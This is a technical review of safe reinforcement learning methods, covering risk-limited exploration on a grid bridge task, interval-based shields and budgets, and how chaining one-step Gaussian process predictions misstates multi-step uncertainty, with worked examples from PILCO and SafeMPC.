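The main test, BridgeCross, is a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent must cross a narrow bridge between unsafe cells. The shortest crossing takes 22 steps. Each move goes in the intended direction 96% of the time and in a random other direction otherwise. With five actions (four directions and staying put), each wrong direction has a 1% chance, so the means of the prior (96, 1, 1, 1, 1) exactly match the true probabilities. A second version adds diagonal moves, for nine actions. The agent sees two steps ahead, the risk horizon is also two steps, and an episode ends at the goal, in an unsafe cell or after 400 steps. The figures are averages over ten agents.

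| Prior and risk limit | Episodes | Crossings, 5 actions | Failures, 5 actions | Crossings, 9 actions | Failures, 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative, 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 299.1 | 173.4 |
| Uninformative, 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 348.9 | 523.2 |
| Weak, 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 444.7 | 38.9 |
| Weak, 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| Confident, 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 391.7 | 15.4 |
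| Confident, 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 430.0 | 2.2 |
| Q-learning with a penalty for harm | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 367.9 | 1,119.2 |

With five actions, Q-learning ended 66% of its episodes in an unsafe cell and found a good route in only about half of the runs. The cautious agents mostly did better on both counts, because an agent that keeps entering unsafe cells near the start rarely reaches the bridge. The comparison somewhat favors the cautious agents, since they can see unsafe cells before entering them, and those with the confident prior start with nearly complete knowledge of the transition probabilities. The fairest comparison is with the agent that uses the uninformative prior and a 33% limit, which failed in 11% of episodes.

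### Why the accurate prior caused more accidents

At a 1% limit and with five actions, the weak prior led to 0.5 failures and the confident prior to 14.4, even though the confident prior was correct. Mitta and colleagues attribute this to how the two agents treated cells next to unsafe ones. Under the weak prior, the estimated chance of slipping into an adjacent unsafe cell is 6.25%, more than six times the true value, so the agent stayed farther away. Maps of visited cells show that the agent with the confident prior regularly used a cell beside an unsafe one, while the agent with the weak prior went one column further before turning.

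The recursion shows why the limit allowed this. Suppose the agent is two cells from a straight edge of unsafe cells and considers moving next to it. The two-step risk is the chance of arriving there times the chance of slipping into an unsafe cell on the next move. Under the confident prior this is 0.96 × 0.01, or 0.96%, which meets a 1% limit once $C(n)$ is close to zero. Under the weak prior it is 0.75 × 0.0625, or 4.7%. The confident agent estimated the risk correctly, and its accidents were ones that a limit of 1% every two steps permits.

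So the weak prior was safer because its errors happened to favor caution. With nine actions, the same prior gave 14.5 failures and only 17.6 crossings, and nearly all the other episodes ran out of time. Keeping the accurate prior and tightening the limit was a better way to reduce accidents. With a limit of 0.33% and five actions, the confident agent failed 1.1 times in 500 episodes and made about 37 more crossings than the agent with the weak prior.

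### The agent that stayed put

The uninformative prior with a 1% limit produced a different problem. One agent kept choosing to stay in a single cell near the danger and spent far more time there than anywhere else. On its first visit, every action had the same estimated risk, far above 1%, so the agent entered safety mode and happened to choose "stay". If one of five outcomes is unsafe, a single harmless attempt lowers the estimate for "stay" from 1/5 to 1/6, while every untried action remains at 1/5. The agent therefore chose "stay" on every later visit and left only when it slipped, which happens once in 25 steps on average.

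With this prior, the agent failed in 28% of its episodes under the strict limit, compared with 11% under the 33% limit. This is probably because the limit no longer affects behaviour when nothing passes the filter, and the agent stays near the danger with poor estimates of how to leave.

Mitta and colleagues also note that a strict limit can stop an agent from ever testing the best action. They regard this as the method working as intended, since an agent that must avoid apparent danger cannot explore everything. That reasoning is fair when an action really is dangerous, but the trapped agent had learned almost nothing about the actions it avoided.

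### Pacman

In the second test, the agent had to collect two pieces of food in a maze while a ghost chased it. The ghost moved towards the agent 90% of the time and at random otherwise. The agent used the uninformative prior and a 33% limit, and training stopped once more than 75% of all episodes so far had succeeded. This took 311 episodes, including 77 failures, with a two-step horizon, and 275 episodes, including 68 failures, with a three-step horizon. Q-learning failed in all 1,500 of its episodes.

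The stopping rule makes both cautious agents' failure rates about 25%, so the experiment shows only that the agent with the longer horizon reached the target 36 episodes sooner. With a single agent in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. Mitta and colleagues add that a longer horizon raises every risk estimate, so lowering the risk limit might have had the same effect.

### How far the bound holds

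The workshop and conference abstracts both give the aim as keeping safety violations "bounded at any point during learning", but the body of the AAAI paper by Mitta and colleagues more cautiously calls $\Phi$ an approximate bound. If the mean and variance were exact, $\Phi$ would be a valid credible bound on the risk of one action followed by a retreat. The experiments need a stronger guarantee than that, and the method weakens the bound in several places.

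The Taylor approximation drops a remainder without bounding it. The mean is exact if no state-action pair can occur twice within the horizon, since the posteriors along each path are then independent. However, the variance is too small. Suppose harm requires two particular outcomes in a row, each with a mean of 20% under the uninformative prior. The approximation gives a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points instead of 5.3, so $\Phi$ is 17.9% instead of 20.0% for $C=0.9$. Cantelli's inequality is loose enough to make up for the error here, since the posterior probability of a risk above 17.9% is only about 3%, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this in every case.

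When a state-action pair can recur, multiplying mean transition probabilities also gives the wrong mean risk. Suppose the agent may stay where it is and then suffer harm from the same action, and both outcomes have a mean of 20% under the uninformative prior. Multiplying the means gives 4%, but the correct figure is 3.3%, because a model that makes one outcome likely leaves less probability for the other. Staying put and then suffering harm is the only kind of recurrence possible in two steps, and here the error overestimates the risk. Over a longer horizon, harm might require the same slip twice. Under the weak prior, the product of means is then 0.39%, about half the correct value of 0.74%.

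The falling confidence requirement is a more serious problem. Because $C(n)$ depends on visits to the state, an action that the agent has never tried there loses its safety margin as the agent tries other actions. For the move away from the unsafe cell under the weak prior, $\Phi$ drops from 23.9% at $C=0.9$ to 12.1% at $C=0.5$ and 8.2% at $C=0.1$, with no new observations of that move. In the limit, $C$ is zero, so the filter checks only the mean, and the statement that the risk is below $\Phi$ "with confidence at least $C$" provides no guarantee.

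Safety mode sets no upper limit on risk. If the lowest-risk action available has an estimated risk of 50%, the agent takes it. This is a reasonable fallback because the agent must take some action, but there can be no guaranteed bound on accidents unless it can be shown that the agent will rarely need safety mode. In this mode the agent also ignores the variance of its risk estimates, so it chooses an untried action with a mean risk of 6.2% over a thoroughly tested one at 6.3%.

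Finally, the estimate covers an action and a retreat, but the agent need not retreat if its next action also passes the filter. With a 33% limit, it could move along the edge of the danger indefinitely, with a 1% chance of slipping in at each step. Even if the risk over any two steps were at most 1%, the total risk could reach 10.5% over a 22-step crossing and 87% over a 400-step episode.

Mitta and colleagues prove that the risk estimate converges to the true risk, and that the error is approximately normal with the estimated variance. The proof assumes that the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. In their introduction, they object to this assumption in ordinary reinforcement learning, and it is false here for any action the filter permanently blocks.

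### Intervals and worst cases

Three papers from 2026 keep the transition counts but replace the Taylor and Cantelli steps with an interval for each transition probability, which gives an interval MDP. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the worst-case model within them gives a valid upper bound on risk over any horizon, without neglecting a Taylor remainder. All three papers use this bound in a shield, a component that restricts the agent to actions whose risk is low enough.

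Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the intervals from a fixed dataset, so the agent does not explore at all. They centre each interval on the most probable value under a Dirichlet posterior and use Hoeffding's inequality for its half-width:

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of observations of the state-action pair and $\delta_T$ is the error probability allowed for each transition. Dividing the total allowed error probability equally among the transitions ensures that all the intervals hold simultaneously with the desired confidence. In four benchmarks, the shield usually prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

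The intervals need far more data than Cantelli's bound. BridgeCross with five actions has about 10,000 possible transitions, so 95% confidence in the whole model allows an error probability of only 0.0005% for each. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 64,500 observations of a state-action pair to reduce the interval's half-width to one percentage point. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for simplicity and note that other methods may give tighter intervals. One is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the counts. If an outcome has not occurred in 1,284 observations, this method puts an upper limit of 1% on its probability at the same confidence.

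### A budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use Clopper–Pearson intervals and also repair the mismatch between a short horizon and a long episode. The agent begins with a violation budget $y$ equal to the total probability of harm allowed for the run. Before each action it assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state. This must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state under the worst plausible model. The shield permits the action if

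$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\le y,$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of transition distributions that fit the intervals. After the move, the budget assigned to the new state becomes the current one. The full method also lets the agent choose at random between actions, in which case the condition applies to the average.

Suppose a rover has a risk budget of 5%, and a move would take it onto ice with probability at most 10% and otherwise onto firm ground. The lowest achievable risk on ice is 30%, so the ice uses 3 percentage points of the budget. The remaining 2 points allow a budget of about 2.2% on firm ground. If the rover reaches firm ground and an identical move is available, that move would again need 3%, so the shield blocks it. A filter that resets its limit to 5% at every step would allow the move each time.

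The guarantee holds because the budget's expected value never rises and the budget must equal 1 in any unsafe state. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state therefore cannot exceed the initial budget, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that an agent that has followed the shield so far always has a permitted way to continue, so there is no need for an unlimited safety mode. If there is too little data to certify any safe policy from the start, the construction fails before the agent acts.

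This happened in tests on a slippery version of Pacman when samples were few. With enough samples, the shields met the required safety level, and reward approached that of a shield with full knowledge of the environment. A shield that treated observed frequencies as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, with three random seeds, so the main support for a small violation probability is the proof.

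However, the data must be collected beforehand. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones, between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator. Without a simulator, a robot would have to take those risks in the real world, which is the problem that Risk-aware Cautious RL aims to solve.

### Learning the intervals while acting

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, again consider an agent that learns as it acts. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and it recomputes its intervals and shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield allows an action if some continuation keeps the risk over the next 100 steps below 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's,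 much as safety mode does. The shield also ignores risk taken earlier in the episode, so the total risk over the run can exceed 5%.

The default intervals have no confidence guarantee. They start wide, and their starting values count as five to ten earlier observations, with the lower weight used when the data contradict them. The researchers also tested Hoeffding intervals, which do have a guarantee, but these sometimes remained too wide to certify actions. A third variant used a single estimate for each probability, with a strong prior that favoured equal probabilities. In a grid with a stationary predator, that agent almost never left the area around its starting point, a problem similar to the one the uninformative prior caused on the bridge.

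Caution could also keep an agent on a poor route. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the default shield's final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the nominal 5%. The agent had found an imperfect route early, and repeated use narrowed the intervals along it while those for the alternatives stayed wide. The worst-case calculation therefore rated the familiar route safest, even if a safer one existed. Recomputing the shield every 250 episodes raised the unsafe share to 12.9%, while recomputing it every 2,000 lowered it to 7.0%. In a task with a gravity well, more frequent recomputation was safer, with unsafe shares of 0% at 250 episodes and 8.2% at 2,000.

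To prevent such lock-in, the agent takes a random action on 5% of steps, ignoring the shield. When these random actions were restricted to the permitted set, the agent stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and reward fell in two of the five environments. But with 5% unshielded steps, a 20-step aircraft episode has a 64% chance of including at least one unshielded action.

Safety also depended heavily on the length of the look-ahead. In one environment the agent chose at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With look-aheads of 6 to 75 steps, the final policy took the dangerous road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as with no shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe. Around the gravity well, extending the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%,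 but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

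## Chaining one-step predictions over many steps

A long look-ahead helps only if the agent can predict that far ahead. The usual method is to predict the next state, treat that prediction as the new starting point and predict again. This is exact when the agent knows the model. With a posterior over models it introduces an error, because feeding the posterior predictive back into itself is equivalent to drawing a new model from the posterior at every step, while the true model, though unknown, stays the same throughout the episode. Uncertainty about the model then acts like noise, which partly cancels out over time. In reality the same mistake recurs at every step, as in the earlier extreme case of the door that either always opens or never does.

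### One hazard, a hundred steps

Take the earlier case of a uniform prior and 98 harmless trials, which gives the hazard $\theta$ a $\text{Beta}(1,99)$ posterior and a 1% chance of harm on the next step. The chained estimate of the risk over $H$ steps and the correct average over models are

$$1-(1-\mathbb{E}[\theta])^H \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^H\right].$$

Chaining the posterior mean hazard of 1% per step over 100 steps gives a risk of $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The correct estimate averages the 100-step risk over the posterior, which gives $1-99/199$, or 50%. At the 95th percentile of the posterior, the hazard is 2.98% per step and the 100-step risk is 95%.

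Chaining overstates the average risk here because the probability of surviving $H$ steps, $(1-\theta)^H$, is convex in $\theta$. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. For example, lowering the hazard from 1% to 0.5% cuts the 100-step risk from 63% to 39%, while raising it by the same amount, to 1.5%, increases the risk only to 78%.

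The chained figure doesn't show how uncertain the agent is about the risk, even though it looks cautious. Under this posterior, the 100-step risk is almost uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with 90% of the probability between 5% and 95%. An agent that needs a 95% credible upper bound should use 95%, which it can't get from the chained calculation.

The overstatement also depends on what counts as harm. Suppose $\theta$ is the chance of a jolt, and the machine breaks at the fifth jolt.

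| | At least one jolt in 100 steps | At least five jolts in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chained one-step prediction | 63% | 0.34% |
| Correct average over models | 50% | 3.0% |
| Model at the 95th percentile | 95% | 18% |

Chaining now understates the average risk by a factor of nine. Five jolts are likely only if the hazard is well above 1%, and chaining averages the high-hazard models with the rest.

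One-step predictions still give the right answer if the agent updates its posterior along the imagined path. After one simulated harmless step the posterior becomes $\text{Beta}(1,100)$, after two it becomes $\text{Beta}(1,101)$, and so on. The probability of 100 harmless steps is then

$$\frac{99}{100}\times\frac{100}{101}\times\cdots\times\frac{198}{199}=\frac{99}{199},$$

which matches the correct average. The simulated steps add no real evidence. They keep the later predictions consistent with the earlier ones.

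### An offset that never goes away

In continuous problems the usual result is that the agent underestimates how far it may drift. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, illustrate this with a one-dimensional system:

$$x_{k+1}=0.95\,x_k+\theta+w_k .$$

For example, $x$ could be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. Steering reduces this distance by 5% at each step, $\theta$ is an unknown constant pull to one side, and $w_k$ is noise drawn anew at each step. Both $\theta$ and $w_k$ have mean 0 and variance 1.

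If $\theta$ is fixed, the car settles around $x=\theta/0.05=20\theta$, where the pull and the steering balance. The pull then contributes a variance of 400 and the noise contributes $1/(1-0.95^2)$, or 10.3, so the standard deviation is about 20. If the calculation redraws $\theta$ at every step, the pull contributes only 10.3, and the standard deviation is about 4.5.

| Steps ahead | Standard deviation, $\theta$ fixed | Standard deviation, $\theta$ redrawn |
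|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Long run | 20.3 | 4.5 |

The two calculations agree exactly for one step, so testing one-step accuracy can't reveal the error. With a wall 15 units away on each side, the chained calculation gives a 0.09% chance of being beyond a wall at a given late step, while the correct figure is 46%.

Hewing and colleagues simulated 20,000 trajectories to compare unknowns that stay fixed with unknowns that are redrawn at every step, and redrawing gave a much narrower spread. They repeated the comparison for an unknown gain, $x_{k+1}=(0.95+\theta)x_k+w_k$. If $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 0.05 and stays fixed, there is a 16% chance that the true gain exceeds 1, in which case the car's distance from the centre grows without limit. If $\theta$ is redrawn at every step, the standard deviation of $x_k$ settles at 3.2.

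A Gaussian process contains the information needed to avoid this error. It assigns a joint normal distribution to the values of the unknown function $f$ at any set of states, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between its values at two of them. The independence assumption keeps the variances $k(x_i,x_i)$ but sets the covariance between different steps to zero:

$$\text{Cov}[f(x_i),f(x_j)]=k(x_i,x_j)\;\longrightarrow\;0 \quad\text{for } i\neq j .$$

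The harm done by assuming that errors at successive steps are independent depends on the kernel's length scale, roughly the distance over which the function's values stay related. Hewing and colleagues compare length scales of 10 and 0.1. At 10, an error at one state implies a similar error at the next, so the system behaves as if it had a fixed offset, while at 0.1 successive errors are nearly unrelated and the assumption does little harm. The assumption is therefore worst for smooth dynamics and small movements, which are common in robotics.

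### Smaller steps, larger errors

Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, found the same mistake in models of continuous time, where it has an odd consequence. Their simplest system is $\dot x=-ax+B$, in which $B$ is an unknown constant with variance $\beta$. To simulate it, a computer divides time into steps of length $h$. The variance of the state $X_n$ then follows

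$$\text{Var}(X_{n+1})=(1-ah)^2\,\text{Var}(X_n)+h^2\beta+2h(1-ah)\,\text{Cov}(X_n,B).$$

The earlier methods that the paper examines omit the last term, which depends on the covariance between the state and $B$. This covariance is zero at the start but not after the first step, because $B$ has then influenced the state. The true long-run variance is $\beta/a^2$. Without the covariance term, the calculation converges to that value multiplied by $ah/(2-ah)$. For $a=1$, this is 5.3% of the true variance with a step of $h=0.1$ and 0.5% with $h=0.01$.

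Unlike most numerical errors, this one grows as the step size shrinks, because a finer simulation draws $B$ more often in the same period and the draws cancel out more completely. The car example fits the same formula with $ah=0.05$, since 10.3 is 2.6% of 400.

Ridderbusch and colleagues conclude that earlier work using Gaussian processes for many-step prediction probably underestimated uncertainty. They add that models that learn a discrete step directly, as most in reinforcement learning do, need further study. A shorter step often means more frequent measurements, and the extra data reduce the model's uncertainty, which may hide part of the error.

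### Keeping one function for the whole path

Hewing and colleagues describe three ways to retain the link between steps. The exact one is to draw a next state, add the simulated transition to the Gaussian process's data as if it were an observation, and draw the following state from the updated model. This is the continuous version of updating the hazard's Beta distribution along an imagined path. Repeating it gives trajectories from the correct distribution, but the computation for each path grows with the cube of the horizon, so a path ten times as long takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

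A faster method samples an entire function at the start of each path. It approximates $f$ as a weighted sum of a finite number of fixed functions, draws the weights once and keeps them for the whole path. Computation then grows only in proportion to the horizon. In Hewing and colleagues' examples, ten functions gave results almost indistinguishable from those of exact sampling. More complex applications typically need hundreds or a few thousand, and accuracy depends on how well the fixed functions can represent the true dynamics.

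The third approach follows the average path without sampling, approximates the dynamics as linear around each point on it, and keeps the covariances between all pairs of steps. Its computation grows with the square of the horizon, whereas that of ordinary chaining grows linearly. Its predictions were almost perfect for the unknown offset but had large errors for the unknown gain. The effect of an unknown gain is proportional to $x$, and the method calculates it along the average path. The calculated effect therefore vanishes as that path approaches zero, even though individual paths may be far from zero and growing.

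Ridderbusch and colleagues use a related approximation for continuous time, called PULL. In one test, they fitted a Gaussian process to nine data points from a nonlinear system, then compared PULL with 5,000 sampled functions, each run from 150 starting points. PULL only slightly underestimated the spread of the sampled paths. Near an unstable point, where the sampled paths split into two groups, PULL followed only one group. They developed the method for one-dimensional systems and did not know whether discrete models allow a similar approximation.

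### What a chained safety probability means

*Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2019) uses chained predictions to decide whether a policy may run on a real machine. The method extends PILCO, a 2011 algorithm by Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen that learns a one-step Gaussian process model and improves a policy by predicting whole episodes.

PILCO represents the state at each step by a normal distribution. A normal distribution passed through a nonlinear function generally stops being normal, and the exact result has no simple formula. Moment matching replaces the result with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. If the Gaussian process predicts the next state with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, the new variance is

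$$\text{Var}(x_{t+1})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2(x_t)\right]+\text{Var}\left[\mu(x_t)\right].$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the one-step prediction, averaged over the possible current states. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing the current state. PILCO computes both exactly for the usual kernel and repeats the calculation at each step until the episode ends. The formula has no term for an error in $f$ that persists from one step to the next.

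Polymenakos and colleagues then estimate the probability $Q$ that the whole episode is safe by multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps:

$$Q\approx\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(x_t \text{ is safe}).$$

The policy runs only if $Q$ exceeds a threshold, 0.9 in the experiments. Otherwise the algorithm gives safety more weight relative to reward and searches again. When a policy passes by a wide margin, the algorithm reduces that weight to allow better performance.

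This calculation assumes independence twice, usually with opposite effects. Multiplying the per-step probabilities of safety tends to understate safety, because a machine that is safe at one step is likely to be safe at the next. If the same 0.5% of trajectories are unsafe at all 20 steps, the probability of a safe episode is 99.5%, but the product is only 90.5%. The calculation also computes the variance in each factor as if the model were redrawn at every step, which can overstate safety.

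These errors need not balance. In the car example, the chained model gives a 99.9% chance of being between the walls at any late step. Over 20 such steps the product is about 98%, so the policy passes easily. The true chance of being between the walls at any one of those steps is only 54%, so the true chance of staying between them for all 20 is at most 54%. $Q$ is therefore an approximate probability for a world whose dynamics change at random at every step. It is also a single average, without the margin for model uncertainty that a credible bound provides.

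The main experiment simulated two cars approaching a junction, with the agent controlling one of them. Over 48 training runs, Polymenakos and colleagues' method had 30 collisions in 526 trials on the simulated system, or 5.7%. PILCO with a fixed penalty for unsafe states had 614 collisions in 720 trials with a penalty weight of 1, 32 with a weight of 10, and 81 with a weight of 20. The best fixed weight had a slightly lower collision rate, 4.4%, so the safety check's main advantage was that the designer did not have to find a good weight in advance.

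A rate of 5.7% is within the 10% limit, but it is weak evidence of whether $Q$ is accurate, because it combines policies that passed with a predicted safety of 91% and those that passed with 99.9%. The limit also applies to each trial separately, and a run could include up to 15 trials.

### Why the assumption survives

In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen already pointed out that PILCO ignores correlations between steps and so underestimates later uncertainty. Their replacement, Deep PILCO, draws a set of neural networks from an approximate posterior and assigns one to each simulated path, or particle. But after every step it fits a normal distribution to all the particles and draws new ones from it, which breaks the link between a particle's position and the network that produced it. In the car example with many particles, the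 spread would again settle at 4.5, as it does when no network is fixed.

Gal and colleagues found this refitting crucial. When the simulated paths split into two groups, often a sign that the policy is losing control, the fitted normal distribution also covers the costly states between them, so the search moves away from such policies. Deep PILCO reached a 25% lower cost than PILCO on a task where a cart must swing up and balance a pendulum. An approximation can therefore help an agent find a good policy while estimating that policy's risk poorly.

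There is also evidence that the choice of propagation method matters little for reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of simulating paths with an ensemble of five neural networks. In one, each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step, and in another it keeps the same network throughout. Keeping the same network allows the two kinds of uncertainty to be separated, because differences between the networks' average paths are epistemic and the spread among particles with the same network is aleatoric. On four simulated control tasks, the type of model had a large effect on reward, while more advanced ways of propagating uncertainty brought only minor improvements.

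That result is a fair reason to skip exact sampling when the aim is average reward. Chua and colleagues' agent also replanned after every action, which limits the damage from poor long-range predictions. However, their tests did not measure accidents, and meeting a safety limit depends on unlikely paths that have little effect on average reward.

In *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) survey a field in which it is still standard to assume independence between steps. Model predictive control plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. Most researchers chain a single one-step model, because separate models for each number of steps ahead have longer inputs and are harder to train. They warn that neglecting the correlations between steps can severely distort the predicted uncertainty.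 Yet of the 30 or so applications in the survey, only two sample whole trajectories, and about a dozen do not propagate uncertainty at all. Some methods avoid the independence assumption without sampling trajectories. SafeMPC, for example, tracks a region meant to contain the state under every plausible dynamics function.

Computation time is the main obstacle because the controller must finish planning before the next action is due. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) still uses moment matching to chain one-step predictions in its method for controlling chemical batch processes, and gives computational efficiency as the reason.

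### When caution at every step is too much

Step-by-step calculations can also overestimate uncertainty. *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) simulates a car that plans three steps ahead. With one-step propagation, the predicted uncertainty grew so much that, three seconds into the run, no collision-free position remained at the third step, so the planner had no solution. To address this, the paper learns the many-step predictions directly.

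Overestimates of this kind arise when a method adds a safety margin at every step. Suppose the constant pull in the lane example is known to be zero, so only noise remains. If the planner sets the noise to its 95th-percentile value of 1.645 at every step, the margin grows to $1.645/0.05$, or 33 units. The true 95th percentile of the car's position is 5.3, because noise rarely pushes in the same direction for long. A margin of 33 units would be correct if the constant pull were the only uncertainty.

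The same problem affects methods that reapply a risk measure at every step, such as Bayesian risk MDPs. Suppose a rover crosses 100 patches of ground, and its posterior for the hazard on each is $\text{Beta}(1,99)$. The patches could all share one unknown hazard, or each could have its own independent hazard.

| Risk over 100 patches | One shared hazard | 100 separate hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Chained one-step prediction | 63% | 63% |
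| Correct average over models | 50% | 63% |
| 95% quantile applied at every step | 95% | 95% |
| Correct 95% credible bound | 95% | 69% |

With separate hazards, chaining gives the correct average, but the repeated quantile is far too cautious. It sets the danger of every patch at its 95th percentile, although the safer patches would largely offset the more dangerous ones. With a shared hazard, the repeated quantile is correct because a model that is unfavourable on one patch is equally unfavourable on all the others.

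The one-step predictions are identical in the two cases, so which column applies depends on how the model relates one step to another. With independent transition counts, the right-hand column applies while a rover keeps entering new states, and the left-hand column applies when it repeats the same action in the same state. A Gaussian process usually falls between the two, depending on its length scale and the distance between the states.

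## Gaussian process models and regions that contain the next state

An agent can also use a Gaussian process to predict many steps ahead without sampling paths. It computes a region that contains the next state under every dynamics function it still considers plausible, then uses that region as the starting point for the following step. Each region allows for the worst plausible error, so it doesn't matter whether errors at successive steps are related. It is hard to decide which functions are plausible and to keep the regions from growing until they are useless.

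### A distribution over functions

Measurements narrow a Gaussian process's distribution over functions, and its kernel $k(z,z')$ determines how far each measurement's influence reaches. Each input $z=(x,u)$ combines a state $x$ with an action $u$. Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019), in *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, describe the posterior as keeping only functions that pass through or near the measured points.

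Suppose the agent has a list $y$ of $n$ measurements of an unknown function $g$, with noise of variance $\lambda^2$, and the prior mean is zero. The posterior for $g(z)$ is then normal, with mean and variance

$$\mu(z)=k_n(z)^{\top}(K+\lambda^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_n(z)^{\top}(K+\lambda^2 I)^{-1}k_n(z).$$

The vector $k_n(z)$ contains the covariances between $z$ and the measured inputs, and the matrix $K$ contains the covariances among the measured inputs. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value $k(z,z)$ minus a reduction due to the data.

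The table shows the effect of a single measurement of 0.5, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and the kernel $k(z,z')=e^{-(z-z')^2/2}$, which has a length scale of 1.

| Distance from the measurement | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

With a Gaussian process, the agent can learn from one measurement about nearby inputs it has never tried, which it cannot do with independent transition counts. However, the variance formula doesn't contain the measured values $y$. A measurement of 50 instead of 0.5 would move the mean a long way but leave the variance unchanged, unless the designer also re-estimated the kernel.

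### Which functions count as plausible

A kernel also defines a family of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Its members are weighted sums of kernel "bumps", possibly infinitely many, and each has a norm:

$$g(z)=\sum_l \alpha_l\,k(z,z_l),\qquad \|g\|^2=\sum_l\sum_m \alpha_l\alpha_m\,k(z_l,z_m).$$

The norm measures how large and rough a function is relative to the kernel. With the kernel in the table, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 3 has a norm of at least 1.4. This minimum is 2.3 for a distance of 1 and 20 for a distance of 0.1.

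The designer chooses a number $B$ and assumes that $\|g\|\le B$. Under this assumption, there is a multiplier $\beta_n$ such that

$$\Pr\left(|g(z)-\mu_n(z)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(z)\ \text{ for all } z \text{ and all } n\right)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a multiplier that the agent can compute from its own data. For a single output it is

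$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+\lambda^{-2}K\right)+2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

Without noise, the error could never exceed the norm times $\sigma_n(z)$, so $B$ alone would be enough. The square-root term accounts for the noise and grows with the amount of information in the measurements and the confidence required.

With $B=1$ and $\delta=5\%$, the single measurement in the table gives $\beta=4.3$, so the band at the measured point has a half-width of 0.42. After 100 measurements at the same point, $\beta$ rises to 4.9 but $\sigma$ falls to 0.01, so the half-width is 0.05. An ordinary 95% credible interval at that point would use a multiplier of 1.96 instead of $\beta$.

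The band is wider because its guarantee is stronger and doesn't treat the prior as a belief. In the theorem, $g$ is a fixed function, and the only randomness is in the measurement noise. The probability $1-\delta$ applies separately to each function with norm at most $B$, however unlikely that function is under the prior. The functions inside the band therefore form a confidence set. Scampicchio and colleagues note that a function drawn from a Gaussian process generally lies outside the kernel's RKHS with probability one, so a designer who took the prior literally would have to reject the theorem's main assumption. The guarantee depends instead on $B$, and whether $B$ can be known is a separate problem.

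*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses an older multiplier, $B+4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)}$, where $\gamma_n$ is the most information that any $n$ measurements could provide. Computing $\gamma_n$ exactly is NP-hard. The factor $\lambda$ can also make this multiplier too small when combined with the posterior formulas above. For example, if $g$ is zero everywhere, $B$ is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, then after one measurement at $\delta=5\%$ the older formula gives a multiplier of about 0.2, while the computable formula gives 4.0. Noise alone puts the estimate more than $0.2\sigma$ from the truth about 80% of the time.

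### One step of SafeMPC

SafeMPC, the method in the 2018 paper, is a form of model predictive control. It splits the dynamics into a known part and an unknown error:

$$x_{t+1}=h(x_t,u_t)+g(x_t,u_t).$$

The prior model $h$ might be a textbook pendulum equation with an approximate mass. The Gaussian process learns the error $g$ from the difference between each observed next state and the one $h$ predicts. The system is deterministic, and only the measurements are noisy.

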